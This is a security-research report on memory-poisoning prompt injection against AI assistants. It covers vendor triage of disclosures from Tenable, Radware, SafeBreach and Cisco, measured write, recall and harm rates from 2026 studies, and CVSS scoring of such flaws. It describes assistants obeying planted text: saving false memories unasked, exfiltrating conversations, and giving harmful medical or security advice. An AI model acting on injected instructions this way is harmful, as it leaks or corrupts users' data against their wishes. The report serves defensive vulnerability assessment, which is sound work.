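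Tenable first asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December 2024, according to the timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*. OpenAI directed it to Bugcrowd, and did so again after Tenable said it couldn't use the platform. On 30 December, OpenAI confirmed that Tenable had the right address, and Tenable sent the full report. OpenAI added another person to the conversation on 3 January. Tenable asked for an update six times between 12 January and 16 March 2025 and records no reply. The advisory lists no fix.

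OpenAI was slow with Tenable generally, so this silence is weak evidence of a low rating. On the same day, Tenable reported a different flaw that let a tailored website distort ChatGPT's search answers. Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* records three replies from OpenAI over the following months, all either acknowledgements or promises to ask the relevant team. That flaw was also unfixed when Tenable published.

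Tenable gave the same "Medium" rating to a flaw that plants a lasting instruction to steal a user's memories and to one that distorts the answer to a search. That rating covers a wide range of scores, so the two flaws' scores may differ, but researchers who think vendors undervalue persistence can't cite Tenable's label as evidence.

The company says it later worked with OpenAI to fix some of the vulnerabilities it found, and that several could still be exploited after the release of GPT-5. It demonstrates the phishing, comment and search attacks on GPT-5, but the memory attack only on the older GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether the memory attack still worked after that release.

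### Reports that led to changes

Radware, another security company, had more success with a similar attack. By the time Radware reported it on 26 September 2025, OpenAI had put two limits on memory. ChatGPT couldn't use memory in a chat after using connectors, and an instruction stored in memory couldn't make it open an attacker's links. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connector, so a file could plant a memory that made ChatGPT fetch an attacker's email before each reply and follow the instructions in it.

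Radware told Bugcrowd that an improved version worked every time, and Bugcrowd reproduced the attack by 30 September. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware gives no severity rating. Radware also altered a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful medical advice, a good example of serious damage without theft. But the same project also demonstrated theft, so OpenAI's fix is weak evidence of how it would have treated the medical attack alone.

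Google gave the strongest response to a project involving memory. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), from the security company SafeBreach, describes injections that arrive in message notifications and work through Gemini's voice assistant. The injections tricked users into approving actions they hadn't understood. Gemini opened smart windows, started a Zoom video stream, saved a false name to memory and scheduled a daily task to read the user's recent messages. After SafeBreach reported its findings in August 2025, Google began what SafeBreach calls a "high-priority effort" and confirmed in November that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks.

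This high severity rating can't be attributed to memory poisoning, since the report also covered control of physical devices, which would justify urgency without the false name. But one of SafeBreach's findings does bear on the earlier Gemini decision. The delayed technique, which had worked on Gemini's other tools, failed on memory and scheduled tasks, and SafeBreach suspected a stricter check there. If so, Google was guarding the save function more closely than the window controls. That check may have been the fix that Rehberger's ticket left open, though neither account confirms it.

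In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic disputed the premise of a report from Cisco but changed its product anyway. Cisco's researchers had shown that a software package could poison the memory of Claude Code. When a user asks the agent to set up a project and approves the installation of its packages, a script in one of them rewrites the agent's memory files. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of those files into its system prompt, the text that sets its basic instructions, so it gave the false notes great authority. The poisoned agent advised storing a secret key directly in shared source code and gave no warning. Cisco did not demonstrate any theft.

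Anthropic replied that it fully trusts the machine's user, and therefore any script running as that user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. But in version 2.1.50, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt. The attack began with ordinary hostile code rather than a prompt injection, so Anthropic's objection is stronger here than it would be for a poisoned web page.

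In a related case from November 2025, the AI security company Mindgard found that a hostile project folder could make Google's coding tool Antigravity overwrite one of its own configuration files. The tool would then run the attacker's command at every launch, even after the user reinstalled it. According to Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025), Google closed the report two days later as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and said it already knew about the issue. Mindgard replied that Google's published list of known issues didn't cover this flaw, and Google reopened the report the same day and passed the bug to the product team. Google's initial view was still that the flaw was "not severe enough to qualify for a reward", but a panel had yet to decide.

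### Whether data theft made the difference

| Report | Reported by | What the attacker gained | Vendor's answer | Memory write afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, May 2024 | Embrace The Red | False or deleted memories | Model safety issue | Still possible |
| ChatGPT for macOS, June 2024 | Embrace The Red | Continuing theft of conversations | Fix for the theft channel | Still possible |
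| Gemini, December 2024 | Embrace The Red | False memories | Low likelihood, low impact | Left to the product team |
| ChatGPT, December 2024 | Tenable | Continuing theft of memories | No assessment recorded | No fix when Tenable published |
| Gemini, August 2025 | SafeBreach | A false memory, scheduled tasks and device control | "High-priority" effort | Blocked by a better classifier |
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Radware | Continuing theft, false medical history | Fix after reproduction | Unclear |
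| Claude Code, 2026 | Cisco | Lasting bad advice | Outside Anthropic's security boundary | Still possible, with less authority over the model |

The two vendors that received reports showing only false memories entered through text treated them as low severity. Reports that also showed theft or unauthorised actions mostly led to fixes. This matches the published rules, which reward reports of exactly those harms.

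It is less clear that theft raised any vendor's rating of the memory flaw, because none of them published two severities for the same flaw. OpenAI did begin to act, but it acted on the theft. The table also has exceptions in both directions. Anthropic changed its product without any theft, while Tenable's report included theft and had no fix after almost three months. Google first judged that the Antigravity flaw didn't merit a reward, even though it let an attacker run any command, which is worse than leaking conversations.

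The more cautious conclusion is that demonstrating data theft adds a second flaw to the report, of a kind the vendor's rules already recognise. The vendor will probably fix that flaw and may leave the memory write alone. OpenAI's 2024 fix showed that the memory write and the image channel used for the theft can be fixed separately, so under the CVE rules a researcher could fairly ask for the memory write to be assessed on its own.

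### Volume, fixes and repeatability

Vendors have stated some of their reasons for low ratings, and others have to be inferred from their rules. One inferred reason is that accepting memory poisoning would attract many trivial reports. Google's worry about endless jailbreaks applies here too, since every new wording, file type or false fact could become another submission. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between its launch in April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. That is about 11 a month, and one person with a list of variations could submit more than that in a day.

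A vendor can manage the volume of reports by grouping together those that involve the same missing control. Every document that gets a memory saved without confirmation exposes the same gap, so later reports would be duplicates. High volume may justify a small reward or none, but it has no bearing on severity.

OpenAI said that model safety issues aren't discrete bugs that it can fix directly, and the cases support this. One of Rehberger's injections stopped working in July 2024, but he soon found another that worked. SafeBreach got past the defences Google had built after an earlier round of attacks. Rehberger also notes that ChatGPT sometimes uses its tools for no good reason, so a false memory could appear with no attacker involved. If the model will always save some bad memories, blocking one route to them may achieve little.

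But the theft channels have been just as hard to close. OpenAI introduced its check on web addresses in 2023, Tenable found a kind of link that the check wrongly trusted, and Radware defeated a later restriction on altering links. OpenAI still treated those leaks as vulnerabilities and kept fixing them, so repeated bypasses can't be a reason to reject memory poisoning while accepting data theft. Memory also has specific defenses. OpenAI separated it from connectors, Anthropic reduced its authority over the model, and Rehberger proposed confirmation before saves and a cap on how many memories one message can create. These wouldn't stop injection, but they would limit what it can change. I think this is the weakest of the vendors' stated reasons, and it concerns how hard a flaw is to fix more than how much harm it does.

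Inconsistent results are a reasonable concern, although none of the vendors cited them in these cases. Rehberger's web-page attack on ChatGPT worked only occasionally, so a triager who tried it twice might have seen nothing. Radware says its attack worked every time. The concern therefore applies to particular reports, not to memory poisoning in general, and a researcher can address it with careful testing.

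### The victim's part and the boundary

Anthropic stated that the Claude Code attack requires the user to work with an untrusted project. Google may have called the Gemini attack "low likelihood" for a similar reason, since the victim has to obtain a hostile document, ask for a summary and then reply with one of the words that trigger the attack. There is also little evidence that memory poisoning is a common crime. In November 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still presented it as something researchers were warning about.

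How much the need for a first step matters depends on how the injection arrives. Installing a stranger's software package is a well-known risk, and developers have some duty to check what they install. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise an article can't first check the comments for hidden instructions. Tenable showed that a user could receive an injection just by asking a question whose answer ChatGPT looked up online. In the Gemini case, the trigger words were among the most common replies to any question. The need for a first step is a good reason to rate an attack lower than one that needs no action, but it doesn't make the finding invalid.

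A triager might also point out that the user can see a false memory and delete it, and that harm is less serious when the victim can notice and undo it. This reason is inferred. ChatGPT displays "Memory updated" when it saves something, Gemini shows a similar notice with a link to the saved list, and both let the user remove entries.

This argument is decent for the hotel note, but it is weaker if the user never looks at the screen, as with the drivers SafeBreach had in mind, or if the notice appears once among many others. In Cisco's demonstration, the script also changed the user's settings to turn Claude Code's automatic memory back on if she had disabled it. Deleting a note doesn't recover data already sent or undo a decision she made because of it. Rehberger could also delete all the memories in an account, and the delete button can't restore them. Visibility should lower the rating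 of a mild false fact, but it is a poor reason to lower the rating of theft or destruction.

Most of the disagreement is about whether a false memory crosses an access boundary. Anthropic said that in Claude Code it does not, and OpenAI's "Model Safety Issue" label implies much the same. On this view, the attacker never logs in, sees nothing and gains no permissions. The assistant saves a note using access the user gave it, through a function designed to save things without being asked. Tenable explains that ChatGPT may store information it considers important even if the user hasn't asked it to. A fact from a document the user shared could qualify.

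Anthropic's argument is sound where the attacker already runs code on the victim's computer. That code could read her files or install other malware, so rewriting a memory file gives the attacker little more. The argument doesn't apply to ChatGPT and Gemini, where the attacker has only a piece of text. Someone who emails a document to a stranger has no right to edit her account, but the assistant makes the edit for him. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the user's stored data as the target.

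Google restricts Gemini's memory tool around untrusted documents, and OpenAI separates memory from connectors, which supports the reading that outside text isn't meant to write to memory. If an attack only persuades a model that was trained to refuse, though, the vendor can cite the CVE rules' advice about imperfect defences. Radware's attack is much harder to dismiss because it got around what Radware describes as a fixed restriction. A researcher reporting a false memory but no data theft should therefore look for a fixed restriction and show the text getting past it. If there isn't one, the remaining argument is Rehberger's, that a stranger changed the user's stored data without her consent.

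## Testing how long an injection lasts and how reliably it acts

A triager is more likely to accept that a stranger's text changed a user's stored data if the report describes the change precisely. Someone rating a poisoned memory should check whether the assistant saves the text without the user's approval, whether the user can see the entry, whether it affects new conversations, and whether it survives an attempt to delete it.

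The rater also needs three rates. The write rate is how often the hostile text gets into memory, the recall rate is how often the assistant loads the saved entry into a later conversation, and the harm rate is how often a loaded entry makes the assistant do what the attacker wanted. If an attack works in 10% of tests because the write usually fails, most targets are safe for good. If recall is what usually fails, nearly every target may be harmed eventually.

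### Approval, visibility and a fair test

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways that injected text can enter an assistant's memory. The text may tell the assistant to save it. The developer may have told the model to save whatever seems useful, so a plausible false statement can be saved without any command. The software may condense a long conversation into notes when it reaches its length limit or ends. Some agents also turn a finished task into a procedure they can reuse. A confirmation step that covers only explicit save commands could miss the other three, so a rater should also check the memory after a long conversation reaches its length limit and after one ends.

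A notice shown after the save doesn't count as approval, and neither does an automatic filter. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested a filter that used a model to help score how far to trust each entry. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, and 54 of the accepted entries were poisoned but had perfect trust scores.

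To check visibility, the rater should open the list of saved memories and copy the exact entry, because the assistant may have reworded the injected text. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's PDF with a payment procedure valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the date, and on 13 July it pays an invoice to an obsolete account. A user who looked through her memories would see the entry, but it would look like an ordinary supplier preference and she would have little chance of recognising it as false.

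A test of persistence needs a new conversation and no access to the original document. If the hostile email is still in the mailbox, the assistant may have read it again instead of remembering it. The test also needs a control, since an assistant might recommend the attacker's hotel chain anyway. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark for memory attacks, runs the same later tasks with clean and poisoned memory, and a rater can make the same comparison with two accounts.

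### How often the assistant saves the text

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed measurements in *Hidden in Memory*. They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning, because the note planted in memory does nothing until a later conversation makes it relevant. They combined documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with 700 attacker goals, of which 500 were false facts about the user, such as a preference or political belief, and 200 were notes meant to make an agent take some action. They refined one reusable wording by having models write and criticise attacks, then tested it on six models.

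When the model itself decided what to save, the write rate for false facts ranged from 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% on GPT-5.5. For action notes it ranged from 6.5%, again on Claude, to 97%. The rate also depended heavily on the attack's wording. An attack adapted from earlier work, which hid the instruction in a fake user review, planted false facts on GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time. A triager's failure to reproduce a save with their own wording is therefore very weak evidence that the original injection doesn't work.

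These were laboratory reconstructions of the assistants, and some relied on leaked or inferred system prompts. The researchers also took attacks that had already worked and tried them by hand on the live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. This is good evidence that laboratory successes carry over to real products, but it isn't an estimate of the products' write rates, because the researchers left out the attacks that had failed.

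In some assistants, a separate model reads each exchange afterwards and decides what to save. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this design too, giving the separate model only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so hostile text had to influence the reply to be saved. Write rates fell for every model, to between 14% and 86% for false facts. In a smaller test, when they changed only the saving model, the average write rate ranged from 24% to 64%. The rate depends on a component that outside researchers usually can't see, so a report should give the product, its version, the memory settings and the test date.

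Dash and colleagues found a similar spread between two agents running the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 cases in which hostile text arrives in files, web pages, emails or tool results. OpenClaw saved the text 34% of the time and HERMES 67%. They attribute most of the gap to HERMES's design, which saves more freely and compresses conversations into memory sooner. For emails, Slack messages and web pages, they placed the hostile text, labelled as untrusted, beside the user's request instead of having the agent fetch it, so the rates may differ in normal use.

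The rater should also count how many times the victim must encounter the text before the injection works. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), one earlier attack worked only after the agent had stored the same text hundreds of times, and software that removes duplicates would stop it.

### How often a saved note comes back and does harm

Recall depends mainly on what the user asks next. Pulipaka and colleagues mixed poisoned notes with harmless ones and started new conversations without the original document. Half of the new questions were related to the note. For these, the assistants recalled 90–95% of the false facts, and a recalled fact affected the assistant's behaviour in 42–85% of cases. For unrelated questions, recall fell to 3–8% and the effect to 0–6%. The assistants recalled action notes more often in unrelated tasks, at 13–18%, and followed 6–17% of those recalled.

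These recall rates come from a design in which a separate model selects the relevant memories. ChatGPT, according to the same researchers, puts every saved memory into the conversation, so recall there should be close to certain and the outcome depends on the harm rate.

A high write rate can mislead if a report gives no other rate. On OpenClaw, Dash and colleagues compared a direct instruction to save something with a delayed one that waits for the user to say something like "yes", much like Embrace The Red's attack on Gemini. The agent saved the delayed version 68% of the time and the direct one only 18%. But a saved note affected the next session in 14% of cases for the delayed version and 44% for the direct one. Multiplying the two rates gives about 9% and 8%, so the attacks are almost equally reliable. Saved notes took effect more often on HERMES (65%), which loads its memory at the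 start of every session, than on OpenClaw (17%), which has to search for it. Dash and colleagues measured recall and its effect together, so their figures don't show whether an agent failed to recall a note or recalled it without acting on it.

Chen and colleagues separated the stages more finely. In the laboratory, they ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. Averaged over the combinations, the hostile content was in memory in 84% of cases, the agent recalled it in 76%, it influenced the agent's decisions in 54%, and the intended harm followed in 50%. Most of the failures after the save came when the agent recalled the content but didn't act on it. They ran each case only once. In some cases the text also arrived as an ordinary user message, so the 84% shouldn't be applied to text on a web page.

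Testing on a new account, which has no stored memories, may exaggerate the danger. Sunil and colleagues attacked an agent that looks up patients' health records and stores memories shared by all staff. Acting as an ordinary user, the attacker planted false notes that redirected one patient's number to another's. With an otherwise empty memory, GPT-4o-mini returned the wrong patient's data in 62% of trials. After the researchers added six genuine entries, two of them about the same patient, this fell to about 7%. It rose again to 38% when the agent loaded ten memories per question instead of three. The exact figures won't transfer to ChatGPT, because the experiment used one pair of patients and small, older models, and selected memories by how closely their spelling matched the question. A rater should still test an account with a realistic number of memories, including some on the same subject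 as the false one.

Genuine memories seem to protect the user more when the model recalls memories than when it saves them. Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 saved false facts at almost the same rate with and without existing memories (28.4% and 28.5%, averaged over several attacks and defences), but Claude saved fewer when it already had memories.

A harm rate measures how often something goes wrong, not how bad it is. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) scored damage from 0 to 1, as the share of a task's requirements that the agent failed to meet, and measured how much more damage each poisoned memory caused than a clean one. Choosing false notes by how often they succeeded, rather than at random, raised the success rate by 17.8 percentage points but the extra damage by only 0.013. Choosing them by the damage they caused raised the extra damage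 by 0.100. A report that gives only a success rate can therefore miss most of what a severity rating should measure.

The results in *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (Atta, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) are harder to use. The paper reports about 1,700 tests of delayed, encoded or stored instructions on five models. ChatGPT carried out 15% of the attacks, Claude 32%, Llama 3 and Mixtral 49% each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 71%, though Gemini received only 96 tests. The abstract gives 49% as the maximum, which conflicts with the Gemini result. Some tests involved deceptive tools, so the rates don't measure memory poisoning alone, and the paper doesn't separate writes to memory from recall.

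The table compares the tests. I calculated the figures marked "about" from the published rates.

| Test | Write | Recall, once saved | Harm, once recalled | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues, laboratory, false facts, related question | 64–99.8% | 90–95% | 42–85% | 41–74% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, laboratory, action notes, related task | 6.5–97% | 94–98% | 60–89% | 3–66% |
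| Pulipaka and colleagues, live websites, preselected attacks | 22–24 of 25 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues, laboratory agents | 84% | About 90% | About 66% | 50% |
| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw in the laboratory | 34% | 17% for recall and harm together | | About 5% |
| Dash and colleagues, HERMES in the laboratory | 67% | 65% for recall and harm together | | About 43% |
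| Sunil and colleagues, laboratory health agent, GPT-4o-mini | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | 62% with empty memory, 7% with six entries |
| Atta and colleagues, five models | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | 15–71% |

None of these studies gives a separate recall rate for a live product. Newer benchmarks may not provide one either, since *MemoryDojo* (2026) also uses only sandboxed tasks and locally hosted memory. A researcher reporting a flaw in ChatGPT or Gemini will have to measure recall using their own account.

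### Whether deletion ends the attack

Deletion is the least tested part of the problem. Pulipaka and colleagues list it among the things they did not evaluate. Chen and colleagues gave each poisoned agent a neutral request to clean up its memory, without saying which entry was bad. The agents removed the hostile content in 86% of cases, but they removed it and kept all their genuine memories in only 56%. That second rate ranged from 21% to 93% depending on the combination of agent, memory system and model.

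Surviving a user's attempts to remove it is a demanding test for an injection, because a user who has found the false entry can usually delete it by hand. A rater should try both deleting the entry and asking the assistant to forget it. After each attempt, they should start a new conversation and ask a related question to see whether the entry still has an effect. The assistant's statement that it has forgotten something is poor evidence, and Chen and colleagues accepted only the state of the stored memory. If the product also draws on old conversations, one of them may still contain the hostile text, so the rater should delete that conversation as well and test again.

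The result affects how long the harm can continue. If the user can remove the note in one step, the note lasts until she notices it. If the note returns, or if she can remove it only by clearing everything, she also has to repair damage that a later vendor fix won't undo.

### Attempts in the wild

In February 2026, Microsoft published evidence that companies were already trying to plant notes much like the hotel note. Its researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 real businesses, in fields including finance, health and legal services. Most of the links were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for a summary of the page and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft traced the practice to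 free tools for marketers that generate such links.

Microsoft did not measure how often the attacks worked. It says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several reported behaviours in its own Copilot. The figure of 50 prompts is a count of different wordings, and Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked them, how many assistants saved the note or whether any recommendation changed. The search could also have missed attacks by other routes, such as hidden text in a document.

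The finding is good evidence about likelihood, because it shows that people with a commercial motive are attempting this, but it provides little evidence about severity. Unlike the injections in the studies above, the prompt reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, so a defence that distrusts text from documents might not catch it. However, the attack does require the victim to click.

### From one conversation to sixty

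A note that an assistant has saved gets a new chance to act in every later conversation. If it acts with probability p in each one, the chance that it acts at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A note that acts in 5% of conversations therefore has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, of acting at least once in 60 conversations. Its chance passes 50%, which is OpenAI's threshold, after 14 conversations.

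The calculation assumes that p is the same in every conversation and that the conversations are independent (the result of one doesn't change the odds in another), but either assumption can be false.

The formula fails most obviously because a note's effect can depend on the subject of the conversation. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 recalled 94% of the false facts when the question was related and used 42% of those it recalled, so it used a false fact for about 39% of related questions. It used none for unrelated questions. At these rates, someone who never asks about hotels is safe from the hotel note however many conversations she has, while someone who asks twice has about a 63% chance of at least one biased answer. For a note like this, n should count only related conversations. Counting all 60 conversations fits better for a data-stealing note that is meant to act whatever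 the user asks.

Successes in different conversations can also share a cause. Suppose the assistant always obeys 5% of saved notes because of their wording and always ignores the rest. The average success rate per conversation is still 5%, but the chance of at least one success after 60 conversations is also 5%, because the same users are affected every time. The expected number of successes per user is three (60 × 0.05) whether or not the conversations are independent, so it is a useful second figure to report.

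The same problem arises when a rater puts a whole-attack rate into the formula. Suppose the assistant saves the note half the time, and a saved note acts in 10% of conversations. The whole-attack rate for one conversation is 5%, and the formula would give 95% over 60 conversations. The true figure is about 50%, because the assistant never saved the note for half of the victims. As in the earlier two-stage example for OpenAI's threshold, the write rate w should be applied only once, giving w × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

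The odds can also change over time. They drop to zero if the user deletes the note, and they may fall as genuine memories build up or when the vendor updates the model. They can also rise. Dash and colleagues describe agents that revise their saved procedures after each use and treat every run without an error as confirmation, so a poisoned procedure may become more entrenched with use.

The formula also shows how many tests a low rate requires. If a note acts in 5% of conversations, a triager who tries two conversations has a 90% chance of never seeing it act. The triager would need 59 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it act at least once. Even 20 failures in a row are consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. A researcher who reports an unreliable attack should therefore include the number of attempts and a log of every result.

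A researcher who tests one saved note in a hundred later conversations learns a lot about that note but very little about the next one, which the assistant may word differently. Saving ten notes separately and testing each in ten later conversations would take about the same effort, and would show whether the results vary more between notes or between conversations.

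## Scoring a persistent injection with CVSS

Once tests have shown what an injection does and how often, someone has to turn the results into a score. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit organisation, maintains CVSS. The scorer picks a value for each metric in a fixed list, and these values determine the score. None of the metrics that affect the score measures persistence, so a persistent injection outscores an otherwise identical one-time injection only if the scorer lets persistence change the value of another metric.

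### The metrics and the formula

CVSS 3.1 has eight base metrics. Four describe how easy the attack is, three describe the damage, and the last, scope, records whether the damage crosses a security boundary. Each metric's value has a weight. FIRST defines the base score as reflecting properties of the vulnerability that stay the same over time and for every user, and the score assumes the reasonable worst case.

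| Metric | What it describes | Values and weights in version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | The access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (0.68 and 0.50 if scope changes) |
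| User interaction (UI) | Whether anyone else has to do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm reaches something under a different security authority | Unchanged or Changed, which selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | Loss of secrecy, of trustworthy data and of service | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out the calculation. When scope is unchanged, it has four steps:

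1. Combined impact = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
2. Impact = 6.42 × combined impact
3. Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
4. Score = impact + exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to the next tenth

A flaw with no impact scores zero. When scope changes, step 2 becomes 7.52 × (combined impact − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined impact − 0.02)¹⁵, and step 4 multiplies the sum by 1.08 before capping and rounding it. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

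FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) specifies version 4.0, which has eleven base metrics. Attack complexity now covers only the defences an attacker must get around, and a new metric, attack requirements (AT), covers other conditions the attack needs. User interaction has three values instead of two. Version 4.0 drops scope, and the scorer instead rates confidentiality, integrity and availability once for the vulnerable system (VC, VI, VA) and again for any other systems the attack harms (SC, SI, SA).

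Version 4.0 also has no simple formula. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), experts compared 270 groups of vectors, and their comparisons were turned into a ranking with the rating method used for chess players. A lookup table gives each group a score, and small adjustments separate the vectors within a group. Only five committee members marked where Medium, High and Critical should begin, so whether a score falls just above or just below one of those lines doesn't deserve much weight.

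### A published rating: Spring AI

CVE-2026-41713 is a memory-poisoning flaw in Spring AI, VMware's open-source toolkit for adding AI features to Java applications. Spring AI's PromptChatMemoryAdvisor component puts stored messages into the model's prompt. A malicious user could write a message that the application stores and the model later interprets "in an unintended way", according to Spring's *CVE-2026-41713* (2026). VMware, which also assigned the CVE number, rated the ease of attack AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N and the damage S:U/C:L/I:H/A:N, according to the official record, MITRE's *Prompt Injection via Memory Poisoning in PromptChatMemoryAdvisor* (2026). These ratings mean that anyone on the internet can attack easily, without an account or a victim's help, and that the attack causes a Low loss of confidentiality and a High loss of integrity.

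The weights give:

- Combined impact: 1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568
- Impact: 6.42 × 0.6568 = 4.217
- Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- Score: 4.217 + 3.887 = 8.104, which rounds up to 8.2

cvelogic's *CVE-2026-41713* lists the two sub-scores as 3.9 and 4.2, which add up to only 8.1. A reader who checks a published score this way will sometimes be a tenth out, because the formula rounds once, at the end.

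If VMware had chosen Low for integrity, the combined impact would have been 0.3916 and the total 6.401, which rounds up to 6.5. The flaw would then have been rated Medium instead of High.

VMware's record doesn't explain the choice of High. The flaw is in a library, and FIRST tells scorers to assume a reasonable worst case for libraries, state their assumptions, and score each product that uses the library separately. High is defensible if the worst case is an agent that makes payments or serves many people from one shared memory. In an application that only answers questions and keeps each visitor's messages in a separate chat, the attacker would mostly affect their own answers, and even Low seems too high. The confidentiality rating is harder to explain, since the description mentions only altered behaviour. Without a confidentiality impact, the score would be 7.5.

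It isn't clear that this flaw is persistent. VMware describes an effect "across conversation turns", meaning from one message to the next. Snyk's *Prompt Injection Affecting org.springframework.ai:spring-ai-client-chat package* (2026) describes an effect "across conversations", which would make it persistent. The two descriptions imply quite different amounts of harm, but both would get the same CVSS vector.

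### A higher score without persistence: EchoLeak

CVE-2025-32711, which its discoverers named EchoLeak, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot about routine work, Copilot would retrieve the email and follow the instructions. According to Positive Technologies' *Microsoft · M365 Copilot · CVE-2025-32711*, Copilot would then collect data from OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams and send it to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports no evidence of real attacks.

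Copilot saved nothing to memory, so any later effect of the email would come from repeated delivery, not persistence. Microsoft still scored EchoLeak 9.3, which is 1.1 points higher than the Spring AI flaw. EchoLeak's vector starts with the same four metric values as Spring AI's and ends with S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N, according to Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

The difference comes entirely from scope. EchoLeak has High confidentiality loss and Low integrity loss, while Spring AI has the reverse, and the formula treats the two pairs identically. With scope unchanged, EchoLeak would also score 8.2. Microsoft presumably chose Changed because the stolen data came from services other than Copilot. A decent argument against this is that Copilot already had permission to read those services. FIRST's guide to version 4.0 describes an application that already has a valid path to shared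 resources. In that example, an attacker who uses the application to reach more of those resources than he should has not harmed a separate system.

### Two variants of one attack

A constructed example shows the effect of each choice. A user asks a hosted assistant to summarise the attacker's web page, and the assistant saves a note without her approval. The note is one of the two from the earlier sections, the hotel note in variant A and the data-stealing note in variant B.

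Both variants share AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/S:U/A:N. Variant A has no confidentiality loss and a Low integrity loss (C:N/I:L). It scores 4.3 if the scorer counts the request for a summary as user interaction and 5.3 if not. Variant B adds a High confidentiality loss (C:H/I:L) and scores 7.1 with user interaction and 8.2 without.

#### Is asking for a summary user interaction?

In version 3.1, interaction is Required if a user has to "take some action" before an attacker can exploit the flaw. Asking for a summary of the attacker's page is such an action, so 4.3 and 7.1 are the safer scores.

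EchoLeak's victim also had to ask Copilot something, yet Microsoft scored User Interaction as None. That is consistent with scoring the constructed case as Required if the metric concerns who brought in the hostile text. Copilot fetched the attacker's email while answering an ordinary question, whereas the user in the constructed case pointed the assistant at the page. By that reasoning, Tenable's attack, in which ChatGPT came across the hostile page in its own search, would also get None. A strict reader could answer that the definition makes no such distinction and that EchoLeak should have been Required, which would lower its score from 9.3 to 8.2.

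After the note is saved, the attack needs no further mistake from the user. CVSS 3.1 can't record this. An attack that needs one click and then runs for months gets the same User Interaction value, Required, as an attack that needs a new click every time.

Version 4.0 has an intermediate value, Passive, for limited and involuntary interaction. FIRST's examples include most stored cross-site scripting, in which a website saves an attacker's script and visitors' browsers run it. Opening a poisoned page, or having an assistant read it, is very similar. Active is for specific, conscious steps, such as accepting a security warning. If an assistant asks before saving a note and the user approves, the attack would move to Active. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found are probably Active too, because FIRST gives that value to reflected cross-site scripting, in which the victim submits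 the attacker's text to the site.

In version 4.0, variant A scores 5.3 and variant B scores 7.1 with Passive interaction. With None, they score 6.9 and 8.8. Whether a summary request counts as interaction therefore changes the score by about 1.6 points in version 4.0, compared with about one point in version 3.1. The choice between Passive and Active matters much less, since Active lowers variant A only from 5.3 to 5.1.

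#### Is an unreliable model high attack complexity?

Language models don't respond the same way every time, and a triager may want to reflect that by rating Attack Complexity as High. This lowers variant A from 4.3 to 3.1, which is Low severity, and variant B from 7.1 to 5.9, which is Medium.

In version 3.1, attack complexity is Low when the attacker "can expect repeatable success" and High when the attack can't succeed at will and the attacker has to invest measurable effort for each target. Success rates from testing help decide between the two. The wording used by Pulipaka and colleagues almost always got false facts saved on GPT-5.5, which is a clear case of Low. With action notes on Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded in fewer than a tenth of attempts, which could reasonably be rated High. FIRST sets no percentage that separates the two ratings.

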